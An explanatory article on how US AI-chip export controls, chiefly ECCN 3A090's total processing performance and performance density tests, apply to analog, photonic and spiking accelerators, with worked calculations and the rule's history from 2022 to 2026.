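# How AI chip export controls measure analog, photonic and spiking hardware

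## Export control lists and the three kinds of non-digital accelerator

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips that train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for dual-use goods. Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of arithmetic operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Both factors have definite values for an ordinary digital chip, because it stores every number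 as a string of ones and zeros and multiplies in step with a clock. Some newer AI accelerators compute with electric current, light or brief pulses, and for them the operation rate or the bit length is open to argument.

In April 2025 the US company Lightmatter announced a processor that uses light to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. TechPowerUp's *Lightmatter Unveils Six‑Chip Photonic AI Processor with Incredible Performance/Watt* puts its speed at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. BIS instructs applicants for AI chip export licences to state the total TPP in block 22(j) of the form, and encourages them to support the calculation in an accompanying letter. An exporter of this processor might simply multiply 65.5 by 16, which gives 1,048. That is well below 4,800, the total at which the main US entry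 for AI chips applies whatever the chip's size.

But the "16-bit" label describes a digital number format, and a beam of light has no bit length. If an official decided that the optical part multiplies at 8 bits, the total would drop to 524. This processor is below the 4,800 threshold either way. A machine five times as fast would total 5,240 at 16 bits and 2,620 at 8 bits, so the official's decision would determine whether it exceeded the threshold.

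An exporter who is unsure how to classify a chip can ask BIS to do it. The request must recommend a classification and support it with an analysis of the chip against the technical parameters in the rules. An exporter who can't recommend one must explain why and identify what in the regulations prevented it, and this explanation could be long for an optical processor.

### How a control list works

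The US list of dual-use goods, the Commerce Control List, has ten categories (electronics is number 3, computers number 4), each divided into the same five groups, lettered A to E. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read an entry's code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. The remaining digits indicate the type of control and distinguish one entry from another. Below its heading, each entry lists the licence requirements, the exceptions that may apply, and the items it controls.

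After finding the right entry, an exporter must also check the destination, because the same item may need a licence for one country and not for another. In a hypothetical example from BIS, an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad, and the item's entry controls it for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. In a table called the Country Chart, Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none under anti-terrorism. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000 for this entry, so the exporter would have to check whether another exception applies.

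Some entries set out their own destination rules or refer to another part of the regulations. An entry's licence requirements can change without any change in the hardware. In February 2025, for example, BIS corrected 3A090's table of licence requirements, a month after the original rule was published (Federal Register, 2025). An item that matches no entry but still falls under the EAR is designated EAR99, and usually ships without a licence unless the destination, buyer or intended use requires one. BIS can also put an item that it thinks deserves control into a temporary series of entries (0A521 for equipment) while it decides on a permanent classification.

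For unusual hardware, the most important feature of an entry is how it identifies the items it controls. A parametric entry, such as 3A090, controls an item when a measured quantity passes a threshold. The present form of 3A090 dates from October 2023, when, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replaced an older paragraph, which had four sub-paragraphs, with two simpler ones. Computers had a parametric entry, 4A003, long before that. BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2012) includes array processors and digital signal processors in that entry. The measure for computers is "adjusted peak performance", which BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines as an adjusted peak rate at which digital computers add and multiply floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. A machine that does only 16-bit arithmetic therefore adds nothing to that figure, however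 fast it runs.

A descriptive entry controls an item for the kind of thing it is, with no performance threshold. Entry 4A004, which names optical and neural computers, is the example closest to the hardware discussed here. Officials and exporters can apply a descriptive entry without measuring anything, but its scope depends on what its words mean, and it can cover a slow laboratory device as well as a fast commercial one. A parametric entry, which sets a performance threshold, lets regulators leave slow devices uncontrolled and change the threshold as technology improves, but it works only if exporters and officials can agree on the measurement.

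Much of the US list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and then put the changes into their own laws. The process is slow. The members met in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 2014, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) put the results into the US list the following May. The changes agreed in 2017 took until October 2018, when BIS revised 50 entries, including 4A004 (Federal Register, 2018). The European Union's dual-use list also draws on Wassenaar, and some US entries carry a note where the two lists differ in scope. BIS wrote 3A090 on its own, outside Wassenaar.

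### Matrix multiplication, bit length and peak speed

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, which are stored numbers learned in training, and adds up the products. Suppose a layer has the inputs 2, 0 and 3 and produces two outputs. The weights for the first output are 4, 5 and 1, and those for the second are 1, 5 and 2.

- First output: 2×4 + 0×5 + 3×1 = 11
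- Second output: 2×1 + 0×5 + 3×2 = 8

Each time the chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, it performs one multiply-accumulate (MAC). The layer takes six MACs, or twelve operations, because by convention the multiplication and the addition count separately. A large language model does this with billions of weights for every word or word fragment it produces, which is why Physics World describes MACs as crucial for AI. This is also why AI uses graphics processors (GPUs). *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) recounts that engineers built GPUs for the linear algebra of computer graphics, and that machine learning turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic.

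Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Two bits can represent four values, and eight bits can represent 256. The inputs in the example would fit into two bits and the weights into three, but a chip that multiplies 8-bit integers handles them all as 8-bit numbers. The US formula uses the largest bit length among the numbers being multiplied, so here it would use 8.

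The formula also uses peak speed, the rate a chip would reach if every multiplier were always busy. A chip with 1,000 multipliers, each completing a billion MACs per second, has a peak of one trillion MACs, or two trillion operations, per second. At 8 bits its TPP is 16. If the memory delivers numbers fast enough for only 400 of the multipliers, the achieved speed is 0.4 trillion MACs per second, but the TPP is still 16. Such gaps are common. Gupta and Reddie point out that even leading implementations of transformers (the networks behind language models) leave much of the hardware idle, because these networks do little arithmetic for each piece of data they fetch from memory. Peak speed is still useful to a regulator because, on a digital chip, anyone can work it out from the design without running a program.

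### Analog, photonic and spiking hardware

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, commonly its electrical conductance. A voltage represents the input. The current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents from all the cells on a shared wire add up, as MfgRobots' *Imec & GlobalFoundries Reveal 2900 TOPS/W Processor‑in‑Memory Chip for Ultra‑Efficient AI* explains. For the tiny layer above, three voltages across six cells would give the answers 11 and 8 as two currents, in one step. Some designs use electric charge instead of current. The chip saves energy because the weights never travel between a memory and a processor. But the result is a continuous, slightly noisy quantity, and a converter has to turn it into bits before digital circuits can use it. Analog chips contain many such circuits. The M1108, an older chip from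 the US company Mythic, has 108 tiles, each with an array of flash memory cells and its converters, a small 32-bit processor, a vector engine, ordinary digital memory and a network router, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor*. An IBM Research talk, *In-memory computing for deep learning inference*, describes a 64-core chip that also combines analog and digital units.

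An "in-memory" chip isn't necessarily analog. The US company d-Matrix makes the Corsair accelerator, which computes inside its memory with digital circuits, as Converge Digest's *d-Matrix Ramps Corsair AI Inference Platform into Full Production* notes. Its TPP can therefore be calculated in the usual way.

In a photonic matrix multiplier, the strength or phase of a light beam carries the input. The beam passes through optical elements whose settings represent the weights, and a detector turns the combined light into a current. The German company Q.ANT does this in thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that changes how it transmits light when a voltage is applied. Several colours can pass through the same elements at once, each carrying its own data, so the chip can perform several multiplications at a time. Memory stays electronic, as MIT News' *Startup Lightmatter accelerates progress toward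 light-speed computing* explains for an earlier Lightmatter chip. Nuno Edgar, who writes a newsletter on optical computing, describes another system in which a GPU or CPU runs the neural network, sends each matrix multiplication to the photonic chip and continues digitally with the result. Electronics feed the light modulators at four billion samples per second and read the results at two billion.

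A spiking processor is modeled on the brain. Its units, called neurons, send each other brief events, or spikes, through weighted connections called synapses. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron adds the connection's weight to a running total, and once the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike. Fraunhofer IIS's *Neurons cast in silicon* describes a small example, a chip with 1,024 neurons for simple signals that change over time. A zero produces no spike, so the chip does no work for it. Moyer's *BrainChip Adds Temporal Networks* reports that chips from the Australian company BrainChip respond only to nonzero values inside the network. For the layer above, such a processor could skip the middle input and do four MACs instead of six. A stricter spiking design might send the input 2 as two spikes and the input 3 as three. Each of the five spikes reaches both outputs, so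 the chip performs ten additions and no multiplications, and still arrives at 11 and 8.

Many spiking processors consist of ordinary digital circuits. Intel's Loihi 2, IBM's TrueNorth and BrainChip's Akida all store weights as bits and send spikes as digital messages. Others are mixed-signal, meaning part analog and part digital. Open Neuromorphic's *Neuromorphic Hardware Guide*, a directory of brain-inspired chips, lists the Pulsar chip from the Dutch company Innatera as one of these. "Non-digital" is therefore a loose label for chips that differ from ordinary ones in two separate ways. Analog and photonic devices use a different kind of signal. The size and speed of the array give a fairly clear count of multiplications, but the numbers inside have no obvious bit length. Digital spiking chips have well-defined bit lengths, but their work has to be counted differently because the amount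 depends on the data and may include no multiplications.

### How far each kind has reached the market

Customers can already buy or test some hardware of each kind, mostly small chips for devices, or cards that work alongside a conventional processor. Mobility Engineering's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications* reports that EnCharge AI launched the EN100, an analog chip for running AI on local devices, in 2025. In May 2026, TetraMem announced that the first samples of its analog chip worked and that evaluation kits would follow in the second half of the year.

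Photonic processors have reached a few computing centres. Q.ANT installed its second-generation processor at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in March 2026, according to Electro Optics' *'World first' industry-ready photonic co-processor*. It works alongside CPUs and GPUs and does not replace them, according to Jon Peddie Research. Peddie's *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (2026) reports that the company showed a newer version in November running a language model together with an AMD GPU, but that commercial systems are not due until the second half of 2027. In China, Lightelligence has an optical matrix card, PACE 2, that Photonics Online (2026) describes as running commercial AI models. The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026) nevertheless judged in June that photonic computing was far from ready for production, and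 the head of a new Shanghai laboratory, which Lightelligence runs jointly with a university, pointed to the lack of mature software. TechPowerUp called the Lightmatter processor commercially available, but Lightmatter's own *A New Kind of Computer*, the safer source, presents it as research and describes the company's business as optical links between chips.

Spiking chips have been on sale the longest and are sold for small, low-power jobs such as processing sensor data. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Neuromorphic the other AI processor*, BrainChip released Akida in 2021 and planned volume production of its AKD1500 for 2026, and Innatera introduced Pulsar in 2025.

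## Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 revision of ECCN 3A090 took effect on 17 November. One of the 43 public comments that BIS (2023) answered was that only a small group of experts in semiconductors and export law could fully understand the 2022 controls. BIS disagreed, but it rewrote 3A090 partly to simplify the arithmetic. The new version tests a chip on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP divided by a particular part of the chip's area.

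### The performance lines

The entry covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", a phrase that BIS does not define there. A chip with such a unit is controlled if its TPP and performance density fall within any of four combinations. BIS restated these combinations in a February 2025 correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

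| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density (TPP per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Chips with the same TPP below 4,800 can get three different results depending on area. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 if the area that counts is 300 mm², so it falls under 3A090.a. At 500 mm² the density is 4 and the chip falls under 3A090.b. At 700 mm² the density is 2.9, and neither paragraph applies.

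The difference between 3A090.a and 3A090.b matters most for sales to China. A data-centre chip in 3A090.b may qualify for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the exporter tells BIS about the sale and waits up to 25 days to learn whether the sale needs a licence. A data-centre chip in 3A090.a can't use that exception. Since April 2024, exporters have had to state the chip's TPP and performance density in the notification and include a data sheet or similar document, according to BIS (2024).

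A note to the entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 from paragraphs a and b, unless their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. A laptop chip with a TPP of 2,000 is therefore outside both paragraphs, whatever its density. The note exempts most of the analog and spiking chips now on sale, but a much smaller share of photonic processors, because their makers are aiming at servers. At 4,800 and above, the entry covers chips for any market, though those not meant for data centres can use the notification exception.

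### How to calculate TPP

The technical notes to 3A090 define TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. Consider a digital accelerator that can complete 300 trillion MACs per second on 8-bit numbers, or 150 trillion on 16-bit numbers:

- At 8 bits: 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800
- At 16 bits: 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800

BIS uses these same figures to illustrate the threshold, and they also show why the formula includes bit length. Digital designers can often build a multiplier that handles either one long number or two short ones in the same time, so halving the bit length doubles the speed and leaves the TPP about the same. Analog and photonic hardware doesn't inherently have this trade-off, so a lower bit length reduces its TPP without increasing its speed.

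MacTOPS is a theoretical peak, and the notes assume it to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in "annual or brochure" ("annual" is presumably a misprint for "manual"). A start-up that advertises an optimistic speed therefore raises its product's TPP. The advertised and theoretical maximums should agree for a digital chip but may differ for an experimental machine, and the notes don't explain which to use when the advertised figure is lower.

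The factor of 2 matches the counting convention on data sheets, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised number of trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length. But the exporter has to know what the manufacturer counted as an operation. The TPP of 1,048 for Lightmatter's photonic processor assumes that the advertised operations are separate multiplications and additions. If each were a complete MAC, the TPP would be 2,096, which is above 1,600, the level from which density matters.

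The notes express a MAC as D = A × B + C, and the bit length depends only on A and B. A chip that multiplies 16-bit inputs by 4-bit weights and accumulates in 32 bits counts as 16-bit. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter calculates TPP for each and uses the highest. Suppose the accelerator above also had a 4-bit mode. At 500 MacTOPS, that mode's TPP would be 4,000, too low to change the chip's TPP, but at 700 MacTOPS it would be 5,600, which would become the chip's TPP.

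A chip's total processing performance is the sum of the contributions from its processing units. If the accelerator also had a separate vector unit that completed 5 trillion MACs per second on 32-bit numbers, that unit would add 2 × 5 × 32 = 320, for a total of 5,120. The notes make no exception for units that cannot all run at once. In an analog chip with digital processors beside its memory arrays, such as Mythic's M1108, the digital processors' contribution can be calculated in the usual way and checked. Only the contribution of the analog arrays, which do most of the multiplying, is open to dispute.

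The last adjustment is for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros. Some chips skip the zeros, and their makers advertise the higher speed this allows. BIS counts the speed on dense matrices, where the chip has to perform every multiplication, so an accelerator rated at 600 MacTOPS with sparsity and 300 without it counts as 300. The note addresses chips that process both kinds of matrix, and it is hard to apply to a spiking processor, which may have no separate dense mode for its maker to rate.

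### Density and the area that counts

A limit on TPP alone is easy to get around, because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. For example, an 810 mm² chip with a TPP of 4,800 could be divided into three 270 mm² chips, each with a TPP of 1,600. Together, the three would do the same work, minus any performance lost to communication between them. If the 4,800 threshold were the only limit, none of the three would be controlled. But dividing the chip leaves its performance density unchanged at 5.93, so all three fall under 3A090.a.2.

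However, the test applies only above a minimum TPP. If a chip with a TPP of 4,800 were split into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,200, below every threshold in the entry. BIS evidently accepted this gap, perhaps because smaller chips need more connections between them. Its published account of the 2023 revision is brief. According to a January 2025 BIS rule, the agency had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, so it tightened the limits to cover them.

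Performance density depends on what BIS calls the applicable die area. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip may contain several. The applicable area includes the full area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, even the parts that do no arithmetic. It excludes memory dies and any die with planar transistors, the older type, in which current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar transistor, the channel is a raised fin or a set of thin sheets, and the gate that switches it surrounds it on several sides. Chipmakers adopted these designs to keep shrinking transistors, and today's leading digital AI chips all use them.

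Ignoring planar silicon can make a large difference to analog and photonic hardware, though it makes little difference to a GPU. Flash memory cells and optical waveguides gain little from the smallest transistors, so companies often make them on older planar processes. They may add a modern digital die to control the rest.

A hypothetical photonic accelerator for data centres has a TPP of 1,700. The multiplying happens on a 500 mm² optical die, made on a planar process, and a 50 mm² non-planar die controls it. Only the non-planar die counts towards the area, so the performance density is 1,700 ÷ 50 = 34. That is nearly six times the 5.92 threshold, which puts the accelerator in 3A090.a. With a 10 mm² control die, the density would be 170. If the optical die also counted, the original 550 mm² design would have a density of 3.1 and fall outside 3A090, because its density would be below 3.2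 and its TPP is below 2,400.

The less modern silicon the package contains, the higher its performance density. A high density here suggests that most of the hardware comes from an old manufacturing process, whereas in a digital chip it suggests an advanced one.

If the designer replaces the control die with a planar one, the applicable die area becomes zero and the performance density is undefined. The technical notes contain no rule for this case. An exporter would argue that a chip without a density can't have a density of "5.92 or more", so only the 4,800 threshold for total processing performance applies. An official could reply that density rises without limit as the area shrinks, and treat a chip with no applicable area as exceeding every density threshold.

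The exporter has the better of this argument. BIS chose to leave planar dies out of the area, and it wrote the density lines as numbers that a chip must reach. Nothing in the notes turns a missing number into a very high one. The result is still odd, because two accelerators that perform identically can end up in opposite positions:

| Data-centre accelerator with a TPP of 1,700 | Applicable die area | Density | Result |
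|---|---|---|---|
| All dies non-planar, 550 mm² | 550 mm² | 3.1 | outside 3A090 |
| Planar optical die, 50 mm² non-planar control die | 50 mm² | 34 | 3A090.a |
| All dies planar | none | undefined | probably outside 3A090 |

The zero-area case rarely matters for digital chips, because a planar digital chip needs a lot of silicon and electricity to reach a TPP of 1,600. Photonic and analog designers hope to exceed that level without modern transistors. If they succeed, a wholly planar accelerator could have a TPP of 4,799, nearly three times the level at which a denser digital chip needs a licence, and still be outside 3A090.

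### The lighter entry below the main lines

Chips that fall below the thresholds in 3A090 may still be on the control list. Entry 3A991.p covers other integrated circuits that perform at least 8 TOPS or transfer at least 150 gigabytes per second through their inputs and outputs. Its licence requirements are much lighter because it controls chips for anti-terrorism reasons, which means exporters need a licence for a few destinations. Most commercial sales to China don't need one unless the buyer or the intended use triggers a separate rule. In 2023, BIS adjusted this entry to match the new 3A090 and made it eligible for an exception covering consumer communication devices.

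The speed threshold of 8 TOPS is low. At 8 bits, it corresponds to a TPP of 64, one twenty-fifth of the lowest threshold in 3A090. It is also stated in operations per second, without bit length, which removes one of the difficulties with non-digital hardware. Lightmatter's processor, for example, is far above 8 TOPS whether its light carries 16 bits or 8. An exporter still has to count operations, which is harder for a spiking chip, but a photonic or analog accelerator of any commercial size should easily meet the threshold.

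The wholly planar accelerator from the table would therefore probably end up here. Its exporter would have to classify it and screen the buyer, but could sell it to most customers in China without a licence. In practice, these export requirements depend on the answer to the zero-area question.

### Changes since 2023

BIS has amended 3A090 several times without changing the formula. In December 2024 it added paragraph c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside AI processors, and uses a threshold based on bandwidth per area instead of TPP. A few weeks later, the AI Diffusion Rule made a larger change by extending the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes both changes.

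The January 2025 due diligence rule addressed the difficulty of verifying TPP. BIS had found that buyers could misstate a chip's performance to the foundry making it, and that the foundry could not easily work out the true figure even from the design file. BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless a trusted designer attests to its TPP and density or a trusted manufacturer attests that it has few enough transistors, generally under 30 billion. The presumption applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, so it does not cover wholly planar chips made on older processes.

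The two tests can give opposite results for the photonic package with the 50 mm² control die. To hold 30 billion transistors, that die would need 600 million per square millimetre, well beyond present manufacturing. A foundry could therefore truthfully attest to a low transistor count and overcome the presumption, even though the package's TPP and performance density put it in 3A090.a.

On 19 November 2026, BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ends the worldwide licence requirement and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, but exempts US-headquartered companies there. The rule also gives some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the foundry presumption. It refers to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the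 term "artificial intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes changes to the rules on destinations, uses and the foundry presumption, but none to the TPP formula or the performance thresholds.

### Other rules that use TPP

Regulators also use TPP outside 3A090. Nine other entries, for products ranging from computers to encryption equipment, have a paragraph ending in ".z" for items that contain a 3A090 chip or match its performance. If the data-centre note excludes an accelerator from 3A090, a server built around it is also outside those paragraphs.

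BIS normally presumes that it will deny applications to sell to China and Macau, but under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) it considers exports from the United States case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the total TPP of the units sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for domestic use. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must confirm the product's specifications, including its TPP.

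A future photonic chip rated at 1,400 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have a TPP of 22,400, and an application to export it would face a presumption of denial. If the same operations were rated at 8 bits, the TPP would be 11,200, and BIS would consider the application on its merits if the chip met the other conditions. A laboratory could measure how many results the chip produced each second, but the rule uses the definition of TPP in 3A090, which has no method for finding the bit length of a light signal.

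The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres. For years BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position that the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 advisory opinion. The new rule restricts some of these rentals. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each. Morrison Foerster note that it also applies across linked data centres that share their work, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

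This control covers only chips and equipment that the list already classifies as advanced, so if one chip's classification is in doubt, the status of a whole data centre can be too. Suppose a data centre in Europe orders 2,500 wholly planar photonic accelerators to serve a Chinese company, and each is rated at 400 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, each has a TPP of 6,400 and falls under 3A090. Their combined TPP is 16 million, and the exporter needs a licence. At 8 bits, each has a TPP of 3,200 and no defined density. If that keeps them out of 3A090, the new rule doesn't apply to them, however many the data centre buys.

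## The 2022 definition that covered analog, photonic and spiking units

The first version of 3A090 was in force from 21 October 2022 until 17 November 2023. It included a method for measuring chips whose numbers have no obvious bit length. It gave analog units their own threshold and named photonic and spiking units in the notes. BIS dropped all of this when it introduced the current formula.

### Four ways to reach 4,800

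The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) first wrote the entry to cover only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than volatile memory. Such a chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more under any of four paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Units that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | digital processor units that execute machine instructions | TOPS × bit length |
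| a.2 | other digital "primitive computational units" | TOPS × bit length |
| a.3 | analog, multi-value or multi-level "primitive computational units" | TOPS × 8 |
| a.4 | any combination of these | sum of the scores |

Machine instructions are the individual commands of a program. The multipliers in a GPU carry out these commands, so they counted under a.1. Paragraph a.2 covered digital circuits that calculate without executing instructions, such as a fixed block of multipliers built for one kind of network. BIS excluded from a.2 any unit already counted under a.1, so no multiplier was counted twice.

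Paragraph a.3 grouped analog units with multi-value circuits, which use more than two states for each digit, and multi-level memory cells, which hold one of, say, 16 charge levels instead of one of two. For all of these, BIS replaced the bit length with a fixed 8. They reached the 4,800 threshold at 600 TOPS (4,800 divided by 8), the same speed as an 8-bit digital chip, so BIS was in effect treating all analog hardware as 8-bit hardware. BIS didn't explain why it chose 8, but the figure probably comes from 8-bit integers, a common format for running trained networks.

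The fixed factor made it unnecessary to determine how many bits a light beam or a current carries. Lightmatter's photonic processor, at 65.5 TOPS, would have scored 524 regardless of what "16-bit" meant on its data sheet. But the factor was crude, because an array whose noise limited its results to 4 bits scored the same as an equally fast one with 10-bit results. Although designers couldn't escape the control by lowering precision, the maker of a 4-bit analog chip could fairly complain that a digital chip with the same speed and precision would score half as much.

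Paragraph a.4 dealt with mixed chips. Suppose a chip has analog arrays rated at 450 TOPS and digital processors that perform 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The arrays score 3,600 and the processors 1,600. Neither reaches 4,800 alone, but the sum is 5,200, so the entry would have covered the chip.

BIS said little in public about the analog threshold. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) summarised the performance threshold as 300 TOPS at 16 bits and didn't mention analog chips. It also described the measures as applying only to "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". But the analog threshold looks like a precaution, because the analog products of the time were probably far slower than 600 TOPS.

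### What counted as a primitive computational unit

BIS defined a primitive computational unit as one that contains zero or more modifiable weights, receives one or more inputs and produces one or more outputs. Each input, weight and output could be an analog signal level or a digital value. This describes almost any circuit that calculates, and the examples in the notes were correspondingly varied:

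- artificial neurons and spiking units
- multiply-accumulate units, floating-point units and analog multipliers
- units that use memristors (resistors that keep whatever resistance a voltage has given them), spintronics (which uses the magnetic orientation of electrons) or magnonics (which uses waves of magnetisation)
- units that use photonics or non-linear optics
- units that use analog or multi-level memory, and multi-value units.

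An exporter who found a chip's units on this list still had to decide whether they were digital or analog, which was usually easy. A photonic multiplier that represents numbers by the strength of a light beam is analog, so it belonged in a.3. Intel's Loihi 2, a digital spiking chip, belonged in a.2.

Mixed-signal spiking chips were harder to classify. BIS allowed each quantity in a unit to be analog or digital, but it didn't say how many had to be analog for the unit to count as analog. If a unit exchanged one-bit spikes and stored its weights as analog values, an exporter who called it digital might multiply its TOPS by 1, while one who called it analog would multiply by 8. The notes didn't settle which was right, but the second reading is better because an analog weight has no bit length to put into a.2.

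### The 2N − 1 rule

The notes also told exporters how to count. Each time a unit updated an output based on N inputs, it performed 2N − 1 operations. The small layer from earlier shows where this comes from. To get 11 from the inputs 2, 0 and 3, a chip performs three multiplications and two additions. That makes five operations, and 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. (The usual convention gives six, because it also counts adding the first product to an empty running total.)

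Now take an analog array with 256 inputs and 256 outputs that produces a new set of outputs every 100 nanoseconds, or ten million times a second:

- Operations per output: 2 × 256 − 1 = 511
- Operations per update of the array: 511 × 256 = 130,816
- Operations per second: 130,816 × 10 million = 1.31 trillion, or 1.31 TOPS

A chip would need 459 such arrays to reach 600 TOPS.

But BIS added that each modifiable weight in the unit counts as an input. Every output of this array depends on 256 signals and 256 weights, so N becomes 512 and each output takes 1,023 operations. By this count the array performs 2.62 TOPS, and 230 arrays are enough to reach the threshold. A chip with 300 arrays would score about 6,290 with the weights counted and about 3,140 without them.

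The literal reading overstates the number of operations. In the small layer, it gives six inputs and eleven operations for an output that takes five operations. BIS may have merged two correct rules. If N counts only the signals, the number of operations is 2N − 1. If N also counts the weights, the number is N − 1, because combining six numbers into one takes five steps. The note used 2N − 1 but counted both signals and weights in N.

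The definition also left unclear how much of the array made up one unit. The calculation above treats each output, with its whole column of cells, as a unit. But the list of examples included analog multipliers, and a single memory cell is one, since it multiplies a voltage by a conductance. If each cell is a unit, it performs one operation per update, or three if its weight counts as an input. The addition on the shared wire then happens outside any unit and is not counted.

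| What counts as a unit | Weights don't count as inputs | Weights count as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One output column | 1.31 TOPS, 459 arrays | 2.62 TOPS, 230 arrays |
| One memory cell | 0.66 TOPS, 916 arrays | 1.97 TOPS, 306 arrays |

The most sensible answer is 1.31 TOPS, which matches the arithmetic the array performs and is almost exactly what a data sheet would state, but an exporter who used it would have departed from the note's wording. Even with the bit length fixed at 8, the official count for the same array could vary by a factor of four, depending on how the note was read.

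Digital accelerators under a.2 had the same problem. A multiply-accumulate unit computes A × B + C. If B is a stored weight, the unit has two other inputs, and it counts as three operations under the rule instead of the usual two. If B counts as an input as well, the total is five. A fixed-function accelerator advertised at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second would score 2,400 by the usual convention, 3,600 with three operations per unit and 6,000 with five.

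### Complaints about "operations"

In September 2023, Gupta and Reddie wrongly gave the analog threshold as 38,400 TOPS, which is 4,800 multiplied by 8. The definition requires dividing by 8, which gives 600 TOPS, so their figure was 64 times too high. They also left bit length out of the digital thresholds and presented the data-transfer condition as an alternative to the others, although a chip had to meet it in every case to be covered.

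BIS had received more than a hundred questions before its October 2022 briefing. One person asked whether the agency had a technical contact who could clarify terms the rule left undefined. Kendler replied that people should submit such questions as comments on the rule.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that one commenter had pointed out a problem with TOPS: it depends on the word "operations", which the rule didn't define and the industry doesn't use consistently. BIS had listed types of operations, including integer, floating-point and bitwise, and had told exporters to break a matrix operation down into its scalar parts. But the list didn't establish how many operations a given circuit performs.

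Another commenter thought that "bit-manipulation operations" could include any kind of data processing, and asked about components for routers and switches. BIS answered that it hadn't intended the controls to reach telecommunications equipment. A third commenter asked for a formula, and another noted that a programmable chip has no inherent ability to calculate and suggested a practical manual.

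BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It discussed a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which advises it on computing controls, but decided that rewriting the entry would be better.

The 2022 definition also needed rewriting for ordinary digital chips. Its notes defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input or output, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits could count as a 32-bit chip, which would double its score. BIS evidently didn't intend this, because its own example gave 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second a score of 4,800. The current definition avoids the problem by using only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

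None of the comments on 3A090 that BIS summarised concerned analog, photonic or spiking units. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for nearly all US chip revenue, asked for simpler rules in a 17-page submission and didn't mention such hardware. USCBC, which represents American companies doing business in China, complained of "definitional ambiguities", but its examples included "facility" and "support". BIS had heard that its counting method was unclear in general, but apparently not that analog hardware posed a special difficulty.

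### The replacement in October 2023

The revised entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and measures them by TPP. It drops paragraphs a.1 to a.4, primitive computational units, the 2N − 1 rule and the factor of 8. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new paragraphs simplified and said that together they expand the control.

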